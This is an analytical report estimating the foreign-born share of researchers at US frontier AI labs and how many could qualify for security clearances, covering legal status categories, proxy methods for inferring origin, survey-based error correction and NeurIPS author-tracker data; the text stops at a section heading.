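# The foreign-born share of researchers at leading US AI labs, and how many could hold security clearances

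## What is being counted, and why citizenship matters

A handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models in the United States. These companies are known as frontier labs. Many of their researchers come from other countries. Some have become American citizens, while others hold green cards or work on temporary visas. These differences hardly matter in a lab's daily work, but they would matter if the US government took over a lab or required researchers at the existing labs to hold security clearances. A clearance is the government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. With rare exceptions, only citizens can get one, so either change could limit how many of today's researchers could stay.

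Neither measure is in force, but people are arguing about both. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. The R Street Institute opposes such proposals in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which says similar ones have accompanied every major technological revolution. Anthropic listed nationalization among its business risks when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026). Advocacy groups have also called foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google a threat to national security, as Casiano reported in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms,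 advocates warn* (2026).

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the closest thing to a trial run. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, told Anthropic it needed a license to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off access for its own foreign-person employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security also cites reporting by The Information that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models in general, but dropped the idea from an executive order after the industry objected.

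The episode was too short to show what a lab loses without these people, but it does show that the government can treat some of a lab's staff differently from the rest at very little notice. Other parts of the government were taking a different approach. A week before the letter, a presidential memorandum had told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which might include help with vetting personnel.

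The number of researchers who could stay also depends on how much of a lab's work the government would restrict. The Just Security proposal would bar certain employees only from narrow tasks, such as tests designed to draw weapons-related information out of a model, and would otherwise let them keep their access to models. Most foreign researchers would then keep most of their work. A headcount matters more under a stricter rule that requires every researcher to hold a clearance.

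### The legal groups

For this purpose a lab's American workforce falls into four groups.

- **US-born citizens** have been citizens from birth. People who were citizens at birth although they came into the world abroad, usually as children of American parents, belong with them.
- **Naturalized citizens** are foreign-born people who have since acquired US citizenship. They can apply for a clearance as any other citizen can.
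- **Permanent residents** hold green cards. They may live and work in the country indefinitely, but they are not citizens.
- **Temporary visa holders** may work for a limited period, usually for a particular employer. The best-known visa of this kind is the H-1B, for jobs that call for highly specialized knowledge.

"Foreign-born" covers the last three of these groups, while "foreign national" covers only permanent residents and visa holders. Export-control law uses a narrower term, "foreign person", for anyone who is not a "US person". US persons include citizens, permanent residents and protected people such as refugees, so the foreign persons at a lab are mainly visa holders. A clearance rule would therefore remove more people than an export rule.

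People also move between the groups, normally from a visa to a green card and then to citizenship, so a lab's mix of visa holders, green card holders and citizens can change from year to year even if nobody joins or leaves. Government policy can slow these moves. The administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labor certification program, a key step toward many employment-based green cards, as Rahman reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026).

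Three invented researchers show why birthplace, place of undergraduate study, citizenship and eligibility for a clearance need to be counted separately. Lin grew up in Wuhan, earned an undergraduate degree there, came to the United States for a doctorate and became a citizen in 2023. Okafor is from Lagos, went to college in Michigan and has a green card. Hale is from Ohio, went to college in Toronto and has large gambling debts.

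| Researcher | Country of first degree | Foreign-born | Foreign national | US person | Could get a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | China | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Okafor | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hale | Canada | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |

The answer is "possibly" for Lin and "doubtful" for Hale because of what the investigation would consider. The government's guidelines weigh factors including foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, as Just Security notes. Lin's relatives in Wuhan could count against a clearance, and Hale's debts certainly would. Okafor's case would not reach the investigation stage.

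An outsider who has only the researchers' CVs might take the country of the first degree as the country of origin. This method, called the undergraduate proxy, is common in research on the AI workforce. It classifies Lin and Hale as foreign and Okafor as American. For these three, it is nearly useless as a guide to clearances, because it marks as foreign the one with the best chance of getting a clearance and as American the one with no chance. The examples were chosen to be difficult for the proxy, which does better for most people, but all three are ordinary types at an American lab. On the usual definition of a foreign person, the June 2026 letter would have affected a colleague on an H-1B but none of these three.

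Published sources often switch between counting people by birthplace and by citizenship. In response to a federal request for information on AI, Oschinski (2025) wrote that more than half of those who finished US doctorates in science and engineering from 2015 through 2017 were foreign nationals, but labeled a nearby chart of computer science doctorates "foreign-born." Lawfare reports together that people born abroad make up roughly 70 percent of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers and that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields. The first group includes many naturalized citizens. The second is defined by citizenship at graduation, and some of those graduates have since become citizens.

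Just Security quotes another figure of roughly 70 percent, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It is the share of leading US-based AI researchers who were foreign-born *or* foreign-educated as of July 2023. That definition would include Lin, Okafor and Hale. Reading the 70 percent as the share who could not get a clearance would greatly overstate that share.

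The error can also run the other way. As many as 3,200 Chinese nationals won approval in recent years for access to the US national laboratories, according to a letter reported by The Washington Times (2026). That count excludes permanent residents, who the letter guesses would add hundreds, perhaps thousands, more Chinese citizens. The guess is loose and comes from people who want the access to end, but they are right that counting only visa holders leaves out some foreign nationals.

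### Which staff, and at which sites

A share also needs a denominator, and a lab offers at least three.

The easiest count to find is the whole payroll. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's share filing, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. But a payroll includes sales, policy, legal and support staff, and Anthropic told investors that it would also need to hire people with experience of running large data centers. The government could replace a cleared accountant far more easily than a cleared expert in training models. Even if nobody had left since the end of 2024, more than four-fifths of the current staff would have joined after that date, so an estimate of staff origins based on 2024 data would leave most of them out.

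A narrower denominator is the research staff, meaning the scientists and engineers who design, train and test models. The labs treat this group as distinct. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for instance, compares how fast coding agent use has grown among the company's researchers and its other teams. The boundary is unclear, since an engineer who keeps a training cluster running may or may not have "research" in the job title.

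A still narrower group is the core, the few people who plan and run the training of the largest models. Its makeup matters most for judging whether a lab could carry on without its foreign staff. It is also the hardest group to observe, because no outsider has a reliable list of its members, and it is so small that a few wrong guesses would change the result substantially.

The choice of which staff to count can change the answer more than any error in the data. A hypothetical lab might have 4,000 employees, all in the United States, including 1,000 research staff, 100 of whom form the core. If foreign nationals number 700 in the whole company, 400 in research and 60 in the core, they make up 17.5 percent of all employees, 40 percent of research staff and 60 percent of the core. All three figures are correct, so someone arguing a position can choose the one that best supports it.

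The foreign share also depends on whether the count includes the American labs' researchers in cities such as London and Zurich. Some of these offices are small. OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Most of the staff in such offices are presumably not US citizens, so including them almost certainly raises the foreign share. If the invented lab had another 150 researchers in Europe, 10 of them American, the foreign-national share of its research staff would rise from 40 to 47 percent with no change in its US staff.

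Research staff at US sites seem the best denominator for the clearance question. A clearance rule would apply to them first, and there are enough of them for a meaningful estimate. Researchers abroad pose a different problem, because a government that ran a lab would have to decide whether to keep its foreign offices at all. The four legal groups have little to do with that decision, since they sort people by their legal status in the United States. Excluding overseas staff does, however, leave out a large part of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

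### From observed origin to clearance

None of these companies publishes the birthplace or citizenship of its researchers, and Just Security states that company-level figures are not public. Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that its political positions might lead to unfavorable treatment over security clearances and to immigration measures against its personnel. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) points out that the warning included no workforce figure.

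Government records give only a partial count. Rahman found in official immigration data that 219 people were approved for H-1B visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Dividing 219 by the company's headcount of 5,300 gives about 4 percent, which is a poor estimate of the foreign share of its staff. The approvals span six years, and some of those people may have left or since obtained green cards. The count also excludes everyone who came with a green card or on another kind of visa, and it does not separate researchers from other staff.

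An estimate therefore has to start from what outsiders can see and work toward what the government would decide. There are four links in the chain:

1. **Observed origin.** This is whatever the public record offers, most often the country of a researcher's first degree.
2. **True birthplace.** Some people with foreign first degrees are Americans who studied abroad, like Hale. Some with American first degrees came to the country as students or as children, like Okafor.
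3. **Current citizenship.** Some of the foreign-born have naturalized. The share depends on how long they have been in the country and on how quickly their visas and green cards came through.
4. **Eligibility for a clearance.** Of the citizens, whether US-born or naturalized, some would fail the investigation. Others might refuse to apply, and a lab would lose them just the same.

Each link needs its own evidence and adds its own error. In a made-up example, 60 of 100 researchers have a first degree from abroad, but 5 of those 60 were born in the US and 8 of the other 40 were born abroad. That makes 63 foreign-born researchers and 37 US-born ones. If a third of the 63 have naturalized, there are 21 naturalized citizens and 42 foreign nationals, for a total of 58 citizens. If nine in ten of the citizens would get a clearance, about 52 of the original 100 could stay. Subtracting the 60 researchers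 with foreign degrees would have given 40.

In this example, mistakes about naturalization matter more than mistakes about birthplace. The birthplace mistakes run in both directions and nearly cancel, so the foreign-born count changes only from 60 to 63. Nothing offsets a mistake about naturalization, so if half of the foreign-born had become citizens instead of a third, the number who could stay would rise from 52 to about 62.

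## How a researcher's national origin is inferred

To infer where a researcher was born, most analysts look up where the researcher earned a first degree. Some run the researcher's name through a classifier, and a few ask the researcher. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, looked up the first degrees of a large group of AI graduates and then surveyed the same people. The survey answers give an estimate of how often the first-degree method is wrong.

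### First degrees and public CVs

The undergraduate proxy uses the country of a researcher's first degree, which analysts usually find on personal websites, department pages or online résumés. The rationale is that most people go to college in the country where they grew up, while many move abroad for graduate school, so a first degree is a better guide to origin than a doctorate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, calls the undergraduate degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". Carnegie's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, uses "Chinese-origin" to mean having an undergraduate degree from China.

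The proxy misclassifies immigrants with American first degrees as natives, and Americans who studied abroad as foreigners. It can also assign a foreigner to the wrong country. For example, an Iranian with a first degree from Toronto is counted as Canadian. This doesn't affect the overall foreign share, but it distorts the count for each country. Fry and Glennon treat Puerto Rico as separate from the United States because of its cultural distance, so they count the two graduates in their sample with Puerto Rican first degrees as immigrants, although people born on the island are US citizens.

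A CV sometimes lists a high school, which is better evidence of national origin than a first degree. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, used the location of an author's high school when it was available and the first degree otherwise. This method assigns people like Okafor, who came from Lagos for college, to the right country if they list their high school. But it can assign two people with the same history to different countries if only one of them lists a high school.

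Many CVs omit even the first degree. MacroPolo left out some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions for this reason. Fry and Glennon searched department websites and online résumés for the first degrees of 1,408 doctoral advisors and could not identify them for 100 advisors, about 7 percent. Engineers at private companies have less reason than professors to publish a full CV, so the gaps are probably larger for lab staff. These gaps could bias estimates of national origin if they aren't random.

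Any large search, automated or not, can attach the wrong person's education to an author with a common name. The 2026 Carnegie study used AI tools to process more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at one conference, far more than its predecessors had handled.

### Names

A name classifier can infer national origin without a CV. Ye, Han and colleagues (2017) introduced one called NamePrism in *Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings*. This free online tool takes a first and last name and returns one of 39 groups, such as Chinese, South Asian or Russian. They trained it on 74 million names of email and Twitter users from 118 countries.

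For each group, the program estimates how common the first name is within the group, how common the last name is, and how large the group is. It multiplies these numbers and picks the group with the largest product, working down from broad regions to narrower groups. The first name helps when several cultures share a surname. "Lee" is common in both Hong Kong and Britain, but "Qiang Lee" is much more likely to be Chinese than "John Lee". When a name is too rare in the training data, the program uses data on names that tend to appear in the same email contact lists, because people mostly write to others of similar background.

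NamePrism is good at inferring origin from names for the groups that matter most in AI. Its score for each group, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the group's members it finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. It scores 0.93 for Chinese names and 0.89 for South Asian names, but 0.66 for Persian names and 0.40 for names it classes as Jewish.

These scores are of little use for an American lab, however. Ye and colleagues left the United States, Canada and Australia out of the training data because they are countries of immigration, so NamePrism has no American group. It classifies a Chinese American whose family has lived in Sacramento for three generations as Chinese, and it probably puts a recent immigrant from Manchester in the same "Celtic English" group as a native of Ohio. It has no group for Taiwan either. The score for Chinese names measures how well the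 program recognizes them among people in other countries, which doesn't indicate how many people with such names in California came from China.

*NameBERT* (2026) compares NamePrism with several other programs, including Name2Nat, which chooses among more than 170 countries. Even with these more detailed categories, two people with the same name get the same label, wherever they were born.

In MacroPolo's data on the 2018 NeurIPS conference, a leading meeting for AI research, 1,087 of 3,824 authors had Chinese surnames. MacroPolo looked up a random 69 of them and estimated from their schooling that 955 of the 1,087 came from China. Relying on surnames alone would therefore have overcounted researchers from China by about 130, or 12 percent of those with Chinese surnames, give or take 8 points. The error rate is probably higher among researchers in the United States, because about a third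 of the 955 worked for Chinese institutions, where few people with Chinese surnames come from outside China. If none of the roughly 130 worked at those institutions, they would make up about 17 percent of the people with Chinese surnames who worked elsewhere.

Fry and Glennon's data on advisors, whom they ran through NamePrism as a check on their main method, support the same conclusion. About 25 percent of the graduates had an advisor with an Asian name, while about 15 percent had an advisor with a first degree from a low- or middle-income Asian country, nearly always China or India. Advisors with first degrees from Japan, South Korea or Taiwan explain little of the gap, since they are only about 2 percent of all advisors. Most of the rest are presumably Asian Americans, people who came from Asia for college, and advisors whose first degree Fry and Glennon did not find.

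Names are still useful for deciding whom to look up, which is how MacroPolo used them. But in a country with many second-generation immigrants, a name is a worse indicator of birthplace than where the researcher earned their first degree.

### Asking the researchers

A survey can ask people where they are from, and those who reply are likely to answer accurately, but what the answers mean depends on the wording. Fry and Glennon asked, "What country did you spend most of your childhood in?" This question identifies people who came for college and Americans who studied abroad, but it misses people who arrived as small children and does not establish citizenship.

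Two more invented researchers help compare the methods. Kwon moved from Seoul to Dallas at age five and went to college in Texas. Wong, a grandchild of immigrants from Guangdong, is from Sacramento and went to college in California. The table gives the likely result for each of them and for the three researchers from the previous section.

| Researcher | Foreign-born | First degree | NamePrism | Childhood question |
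|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Yes | China | Chinese | China |
| Okafor | Yes | United States (wrong) | West African | Nigeria |
| Hale | No | Canada (wrong) | Celtic English | United States |
| Kwon | Yes | United States (wrong) | South Korean | United States (wrong) |
| Wong | No | United States | Chinese (wrong) | United States |

The childhood question does best here, with one mistake in five. Its weakness is that most people do not answer surveys.

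### Fry and Glennon's test of the proxy

The graduates in the study finished doctorates between 2014 and 2018 at the twenty US institutions ranked highest in AI-related fields. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had assembled most of the data in 2020. It searched dissertations for terms such as "random forest", a machine-learning method, and removed those that used the terms in an unrelated sense. Graduates from any department could qualify, so the sample includes 782 engineers and 406 computer scientists, along with smaller numbers of mathematicians, physicists and others. To be included, graduates also needed a public record of their education and jobs, and at least one known advisor.

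Of the remaining 1,757 people, 839 had a first degree from the United States and 918 had one from elsewhere, so the observed immigrant share is 52 percent. China accounts for 360 of the foreign degrees and India for 143, followed by Iran, South Korea and Taiwan.

Fry and Glennon expected this figure to be somewhat low because it leaves out people who immigrated before college or to attend it. They were reassured by estimates that students who had immigrated before college made up only about 3 percent of US undergraduates in 2011 and 5.6 percent in 2022. But those estimates cover all undergraduates, and people who go on to AI doctorates at top universities are not typical of that group.

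The survey offers a more direct check. Fry and Glennon found email addresses for 1,577 of the graduates, wrote to them twice, and got completed surveys from 14 percent, or roughly 220 people. Judged by where respondents said they had grown up, the proxy had correctly labeled 81 percent of immigrants (its sensitivity) and 98 percent of natives (its specificity). Fry and Glennon describe the result as reassuring, and it probably is for their study's purpose, which is to compare immigrants with natives. It is less reassuring for counting immigrants, because missing 19 percent of immigrants while mislabeling only 2 percent of natives pushes the total well below the truth.

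### Correcting an observed share

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease, and their standard correction works here too. The people whom the proxy labels as immigrants consist of true immigrants it caught and natives it mislabeled:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

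**true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In Fry and Glennon's sample the observed share is 0.522, so the true share is (0.522 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.81 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.502 / 0.79, or about 64 percent. As a check, 64 percent of the 1,757 graduates is about 1,118 people who grew up abroad. The proxy correctly identifies 81 percent of them, or 905, and mislabels 2 percent of the 639 natives, or 13, as immigrants. The total is 918, the number Fry and Glennon observed. The correction adds 200 immigrants to the count, all with American first degrees on their CVs.

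The answer depends heavily on the sensitivity and less on the specificity, at least over the likely range:

| Sensitivity | True share if specificity is 98% | True share if specificity is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 73% |
| 81% | 64% | 62% |
| 90% | 57% | 56% |

The 81 percent sensitivity estimate rests on a small sample: the response rates imply that only about 100 respondents had grown up abroad, and that the proxy missed about 19 of them. Chance alone could put the true sensitivity anywhere from about 72 to 88 percent. The corrected share would be 72 percent at the low end of that range and 58 percent at the high end. The specificity estimate depends on even fewer errors, perhaps two or three mislabeled natives.

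A larger worry is that 17 percent of graduates with an American first degree answered the survey, compared with 9 percent of those with a foreign one. If foreigners who came to the US for college answered at the same rate as their American classmates, the survey overrepresents the people the proxy misses and makes the proxy look less accurate than it is.

A different calculation avoids this problem. The published rates imply that about 13 percent of respondents with American first degrees grew up abroad, as did about 97 percent of those with foreign ones. Applying these percentages to the full sample, which has 839 graduates with American first degrees and 918 with foreign ones, gives about 1,000 immigrants, or 57 percent of the total.

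The 64 percent figure is right if growing up abroad makes people less likely to answer, wherever they earned their first degree, and 57 percent is right if going to college abroad does. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and both may be partly true, so about 60 percent seems a sensible central guess for this sample. Both calculations put the true share above the observed 52 percent, but they assume that the graduates who did not answer resemble those with the same background who did. That is a big assumption, because 86 percent did not answer.

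### Using the error rates elsewhere

The 81 and 98 percent figures may not hold for every list of AI researchers. Name classifiers can be less accurate on names from a new source. EthnicSeer, an older program than NamePrism, scored 0.75 on the Wikipedia names it was trained on, but 0.57 when Ye and colleagues tried it on names from email and Twitter. The undergraduate proxy has no training data to overfit, but its error rates also depend on which people are on the list.

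The graduates in the study mostly started college in the 2000s or around 2010. The two enrollment estimates weakly suggest that more of today's younger researchers came to the United States before or during college. If so, the proxy will miss more of them than it did of the graduates in the study.

The proxy's sensitivity also depends on staff qualifications. Everyone in the study has an American doctorate, and many foreigners first came to the country to earn one. A lab also employs engineers who stopped at a bachelor's degree. The proxy always labels a foreigner whose only degree is an American bachelor's as a native, so its sensitivity is likely to be lower for these engineers. Staff recruited directly from universities abroad raise its sensitivity, because it identifies nearly all of them as foreign.

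The proxy's overall sensitivity can shift with the mix of countries alone. Suppose it catches 90 percent of researchers from country A, who mostly arrive for graduate school, but only 60 percent of those from country B, who often arrive for college. If 70 percent of a lab's immigrants are from A and 30 percent from B, the overall sensitivity is 81 percent. If the proportions are reversed, it falls to 69 percent. The raw count would also understate B's share of immigrants, and a single correction for all immigrants would not fix that. An analyst would need separate error rates for China, India and every other large source of talent, and about 100 immigrant respondents are far too few to estimate them.

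If the observed share is higher than the sensitivity, the corrected share exceeds 100 percent, which shows that the error rates do not fit the team. With Fry and Glennon's rates, a team in which 90 of 100 researchers have foreign first degrees would come out as 111 percent immigrant. Either the proxy caught more than 81 percent of the immigrants on that team, or the team is too small for the average rates to mean much. At an ordinary observed share like 50 or 60 percent, a wrong sensitivity still produces a plausible result, so the error is easy to miss.

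Because the survey asked about childhood, even with exact error rates the corrected figure would estimate how many researchers grew up abroad, not how many were born there. It counts people like Kwon as native, so the foreign-born share is probably higher by an unknown amount. This matters less for clearances, because someone who has lived in the United States since the age of five has had much longer to become a citizen than someone who arrived for a doctorate.

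## What conference author lists show

The best-known figures on where AI researchers in the US come from are based on the author lists of one conference, NeurIPS, and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for country of origin. MacroPolo counted authors by country for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. It closed in 2025, and Carnegie's China center repeated the count for that year's conference. In all three years, between 63 and 69 percent of the researchers at US institutions had a first degree from another country. However, the counts combine companies and universities, and none gives separate figures for the frontier labs.

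### How the trackers work

A tracker starts from the papers that NeurIPS accepted in a given year. Analysts sample the authors and look up where each one earned a first degree, went to graduate school and now works. The Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organization, described the procedure in *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*. The country of the first degree counts as the researcher's origin, and the employer's country counts as the place of work. Someone with a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon and a job at Google therefore counts as a researcher of Chinese origin at a US institution.

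Analysts chose NeurIPS because it is selective. It accepted 21.6 percent of submissions in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022, so MacroPolo called its authors "top-tier" researchers, roughly the best fifth of the field. That label is generous because the acceptance rate applies to papers, and a first-year student who ran some of the experiments counts as much as the professor who designed them. The conference has also grown, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025.

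Two of MacroPolo's rules matter for studying American labs. It included current graduate students and treated their universities as their workplaces. It also assigned each institution to the country of its headquarters, at least when describing the staff of US institutions. According to its notes on the 2018 data, a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab therefore counted as working at a US institution. For some other figures, MacroPolo used the country where the researcher lived.

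### The 2019 and 2022 counts

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that two-thirds of the top-tier researchers at US institutions in 2019 had gone to college in another country. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) broke down the same data further in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* The sample had 675 researchers, about 400 of whom (59 percent) worked or studied at US institutions. Of those, 31 percent had a first degree from the United States, 27 percent from China, 11 percent from Europe, 11 percent from India and 20 percent from elsewhere.

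The foreign-degree share was therefore 69 percent, a little above MacroPolo's "two-thirds". With about 400 people, chance alone could move the share four or five points either way.

For the 2022 conference, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 75 percent of the top-tier researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in the United States or China. The news site KrASIA reports that 38 percent had earned theirs in China, so 37 percent had US first degrees and the other 63 percent had foreign ones.

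The drop from 69 to 63 percent in the share of researchers with foreign degrees could easily be chance if the 2022 sample was about as large as the 2019 one, but the change in the mix of countries is too big to be chance. The Chinese share rose from 27 to 38 percent in three years, while the share from all other foreign countries fell from 42 to 25 percent. Chinese graduates went from about two-fifths of the researchers with foreign degrees in 2019 to three-fifths in 2022.

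MacroPolo counted everyone working outside the country of their first degree as an immigrant or foreign national. Some of them had surely become US citizens by the time they appeared in the sample.

### The 2025 count

Carnegie's September 2026 edition applied the same method to a sample of 10,280 authors, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, who wrote the study with Binyi Yang. The career histories came from OpenReview, the conference's submission website, where researchers enter their own education and jobs. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) reports that Ma and Yang had people check how the AI tools had processed these entries.

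The 2025 sample is large enough to nearly eliminate random error, but it may be biased. Earlier editions drew authors at random, whereas the 2025 sample consists of people with a full history from first degree to current employer. People who complete their online profiles may differ from those who don't. For example, students looking for jobs have more reason to keep a profile complete than senior staff at a secretive company.

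Most headlines about the study concerned the worldwide totals. Of the researchers in the sample, 57 percent had first degrees from China and 13 percent from the United States. These figures cover the whole conference, including the 41 percent of researchers who work in China, so they do not mean that 87 percent of researchers at American labs are foreign.

The share for the United States alone follows from three of Carnegie's headline figures. Americans by first degree were 13 percent of the sample, 89 percent of them worked in the United States, and 34 percent of the whole sample worked there. So:

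US first-degree share among US-based researchers = (13% × 89%) / 34% = 11.6 / 34 ≈ 34%

The other 66 percent had foreign first degrees. The published inputs are rounded, so the true figure could be from about 65 to 68 percent.

The same calculation on the 2019 data reproduces the share that Sheehan and Zhuang reported. Authors counted as American by their first degree made up 20 percent of that sample, and about nine in ten of them had stayed in the United States, which is about 18 percent of the sample. Since 59 percent of all authors were at US institutions, the share is 18 / 59, or 31 percent.

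Carnegie's migration figures allow another check. In its sample, 2,145 more researchers worked in the United States than had gone to college there. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 34.2 percent of the 10,280 researchers, or 3,516, worked in the country. Subtracting 2,145 leaves about 1,371 with American first degrees. If 89 percent of them stayed, they numbered 1,220, or just under 35 percent of the researchers in the United States, which puts the foreign-degree share at about 65 percent.

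The Economist independently got almost the same result by applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. At American institutions, about 35 percent of the authors had a Chinese first degree and about as many had an American one, so about 65 percent had foreign first degrees. The agreement with a random sample suggests that Carnegie's reliance on complete profiles did little to distort its total.

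The two counts differ more on the Chinese share. Carnegie reports that the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Adding that to the 2022 edition's 38 percent gives 42 percent, compared with The Economist's 35 percent, a gap too wide to be due to chance alone.

One likely reason is that Ma and Yang may have started from a 2022 figure other than 38 percent. Another is that The Economist chose papers at random, which makes its sample more likely to include people who write many papers, such as professors with large research groups. These people may come from different countries than the average author.

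Carnegie's data also put an upper limit on the share of US-based researchers with Chinese first degrees. About 5,860 people in its sample had such degrees, and 31 percent of them, or about 1,820, worked outside China. If all of them worked in the United States, they would make up 52 percent of the researchers there. Some work in Singapore, Britain and elsewhere, so the true share must be lower, and 35 to 42 percent seems a fair range.

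| Count | US first degree | Chinese first degree | Other first degree | All foreign first degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 31% | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 37% | 38% | 25% | 63% |
| Carnegie, 2025 (derived) | 34% | about 42% | about 24% | 66% |
| The Economist, 2025 | about 35% | about 35% | about 30% | about 65% |

These figures are all shares of researchers at US institutions, and all are subject to the errors of the undergraduate proxy. The two corrections based on Fry and Glennon's survey would raise the 66 percent figure to about 68 or 81 percent, so the choice of correction affects the estimate more than the choice of tracker does.

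### Do the 2022 figures match?

Carnegie compares 2025 with 2022 throughout, so its 2022 figures should match those in MacroPolo's edition, and some do to within a percentage point. Carnegie's numbers imply that 46 percent of the 2022 authors had Chinese first degrees, while MacroPolo had reported 47 percent. Carnegie puts the share working in China at 27 percent, while Sheehan and Zhuang, also writing for Carnegie, had put it at 28 percent. Rounding or small corrections to the data could explain these differences.

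Carnegie's 2026 edition puts the share working in the United States in 2022 at 46 percent, but Sheehan and Zhuang, writing nine months earlier, gave 42 percent for what should be the same data. The choice affects the study's main finding, because the American share fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025 using the newer figure but by only 8 using the older one.

A switch between the two ways of locating researchers might explain the change. Counting researchers in the country where their employer is headquartered moves Microsoft's Beijing staff from the Chinese total to the US total, which would raise the US share and lower the Chinese share, as in the newer figures. This is a guess, and a revised sample could have had the same effect.

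The discrepancy matters much less for the foreign-degree share. About 18 percent of all authors in 2022 had gone to college in the United States, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. If nine in ten of them stayed, as in 2019, they made up 39 percent of US-based researchers by the older figure and 35 percent by the newer one. The 37 percent derived from the published edition is halfway between, so this comparison doesn't show which figure is right, but the foreign-degree share is between 61 and 65 percent either way.

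### The most prominent researchers

A conference author list counts a new student the same as a famous scientist. *Voices of Innovation* (2023), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers only leading researchers. It is the source of the 70 percent figure that Just Security quotes. CSET searched a database of 460,609 AI papers that people at US institutions published between 2010 and 2021. It then listed the top 100 researchers by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, a score that rewards having many papers that are each cited many times. Because the three lists overlap, they contain 217 different people.

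CSET's staff then searched résumés, biographies, Wikipedia pages and interviews for signs of a foreign background. They counted birth abroad, a foreign high school or any foreign degree, including a doctorate. They found such evidence for 152 of the 217, or 70 percent. China was the likely country of origin for 50, India for 14, the United Kingdom for 10 and Taiwan for 9.

The definition is broader than the undergraduate proxy, since an American with a master's degree from the University of Cambridge would count as foreign-educated. But CSET treated unclear cases as domestic, so it probably missed some immigrants who say little publicly about their childhood. These errors have opposite effects on the estimate, and their sizes are unknown.

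The 70 percent also covers people who were not all in the country at the same time. By September 2022, about 13 percent of the 152 had left for institutions abroad. If none of the 65 others left, removing those roughly 20 people would lower the share to 132 of 197, or 67 percent. That is close to the conference figures, but the populations are very different, since most of CSET's researchers were over 45 and many had retired.

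Most of the foreign-born researchers in this group came to the United States before 2010, and their age probably explains why only a third are from China, compared with more than half in the recent conference data. Lab staff are presumably much younger, so the trackers are the better guide to which countries they come from.

### Who stayed

A sample from one year can mislead if foreign researchers soon go home. To find out how many do, Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample in late 2025. It included exactly 100 people at US institutions whose first degrees were from China, and they looked up where each was now working. (The sample's percentages imply slightly more than 100, perhaps because they leave out authors whose education the analysts could not trace.)

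Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at US institutions six years later, 10 had left for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true stay rate for researchers of this kind could be from about 79 to 92 percent. The high stay rate is still striking, because those six years included a pandemic, long visa delays and several failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists.

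In the follow-up, 41 of the 87 who stayed worked for US companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral positions. More than half of the company group worked for one of seven large technology firms, including Google and Meta. Many had moved there from universities since 2019, so a list of academic authors includes some future company staff.

Sheehan and Zhuang did not trace the authors with American first degrees, so the study has no comparison group. Those authors may have joined companies at a higher or lower rate than the Chinese authors. If 60 percent of the Americans had moved to industry but only 47 percent of the Chinese, the companies would have a smaller Chinese share than the conference, even with the same stay rate.

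The follow-up covers only people who were already in the country, so it does not measure how many new researchers are arriving. The share of Chinese graduates who stay in China to work has risen since 2019. A count of the losses may also understate their importance, since one of the ten who returned, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

### How well the samples fit a frontier lab

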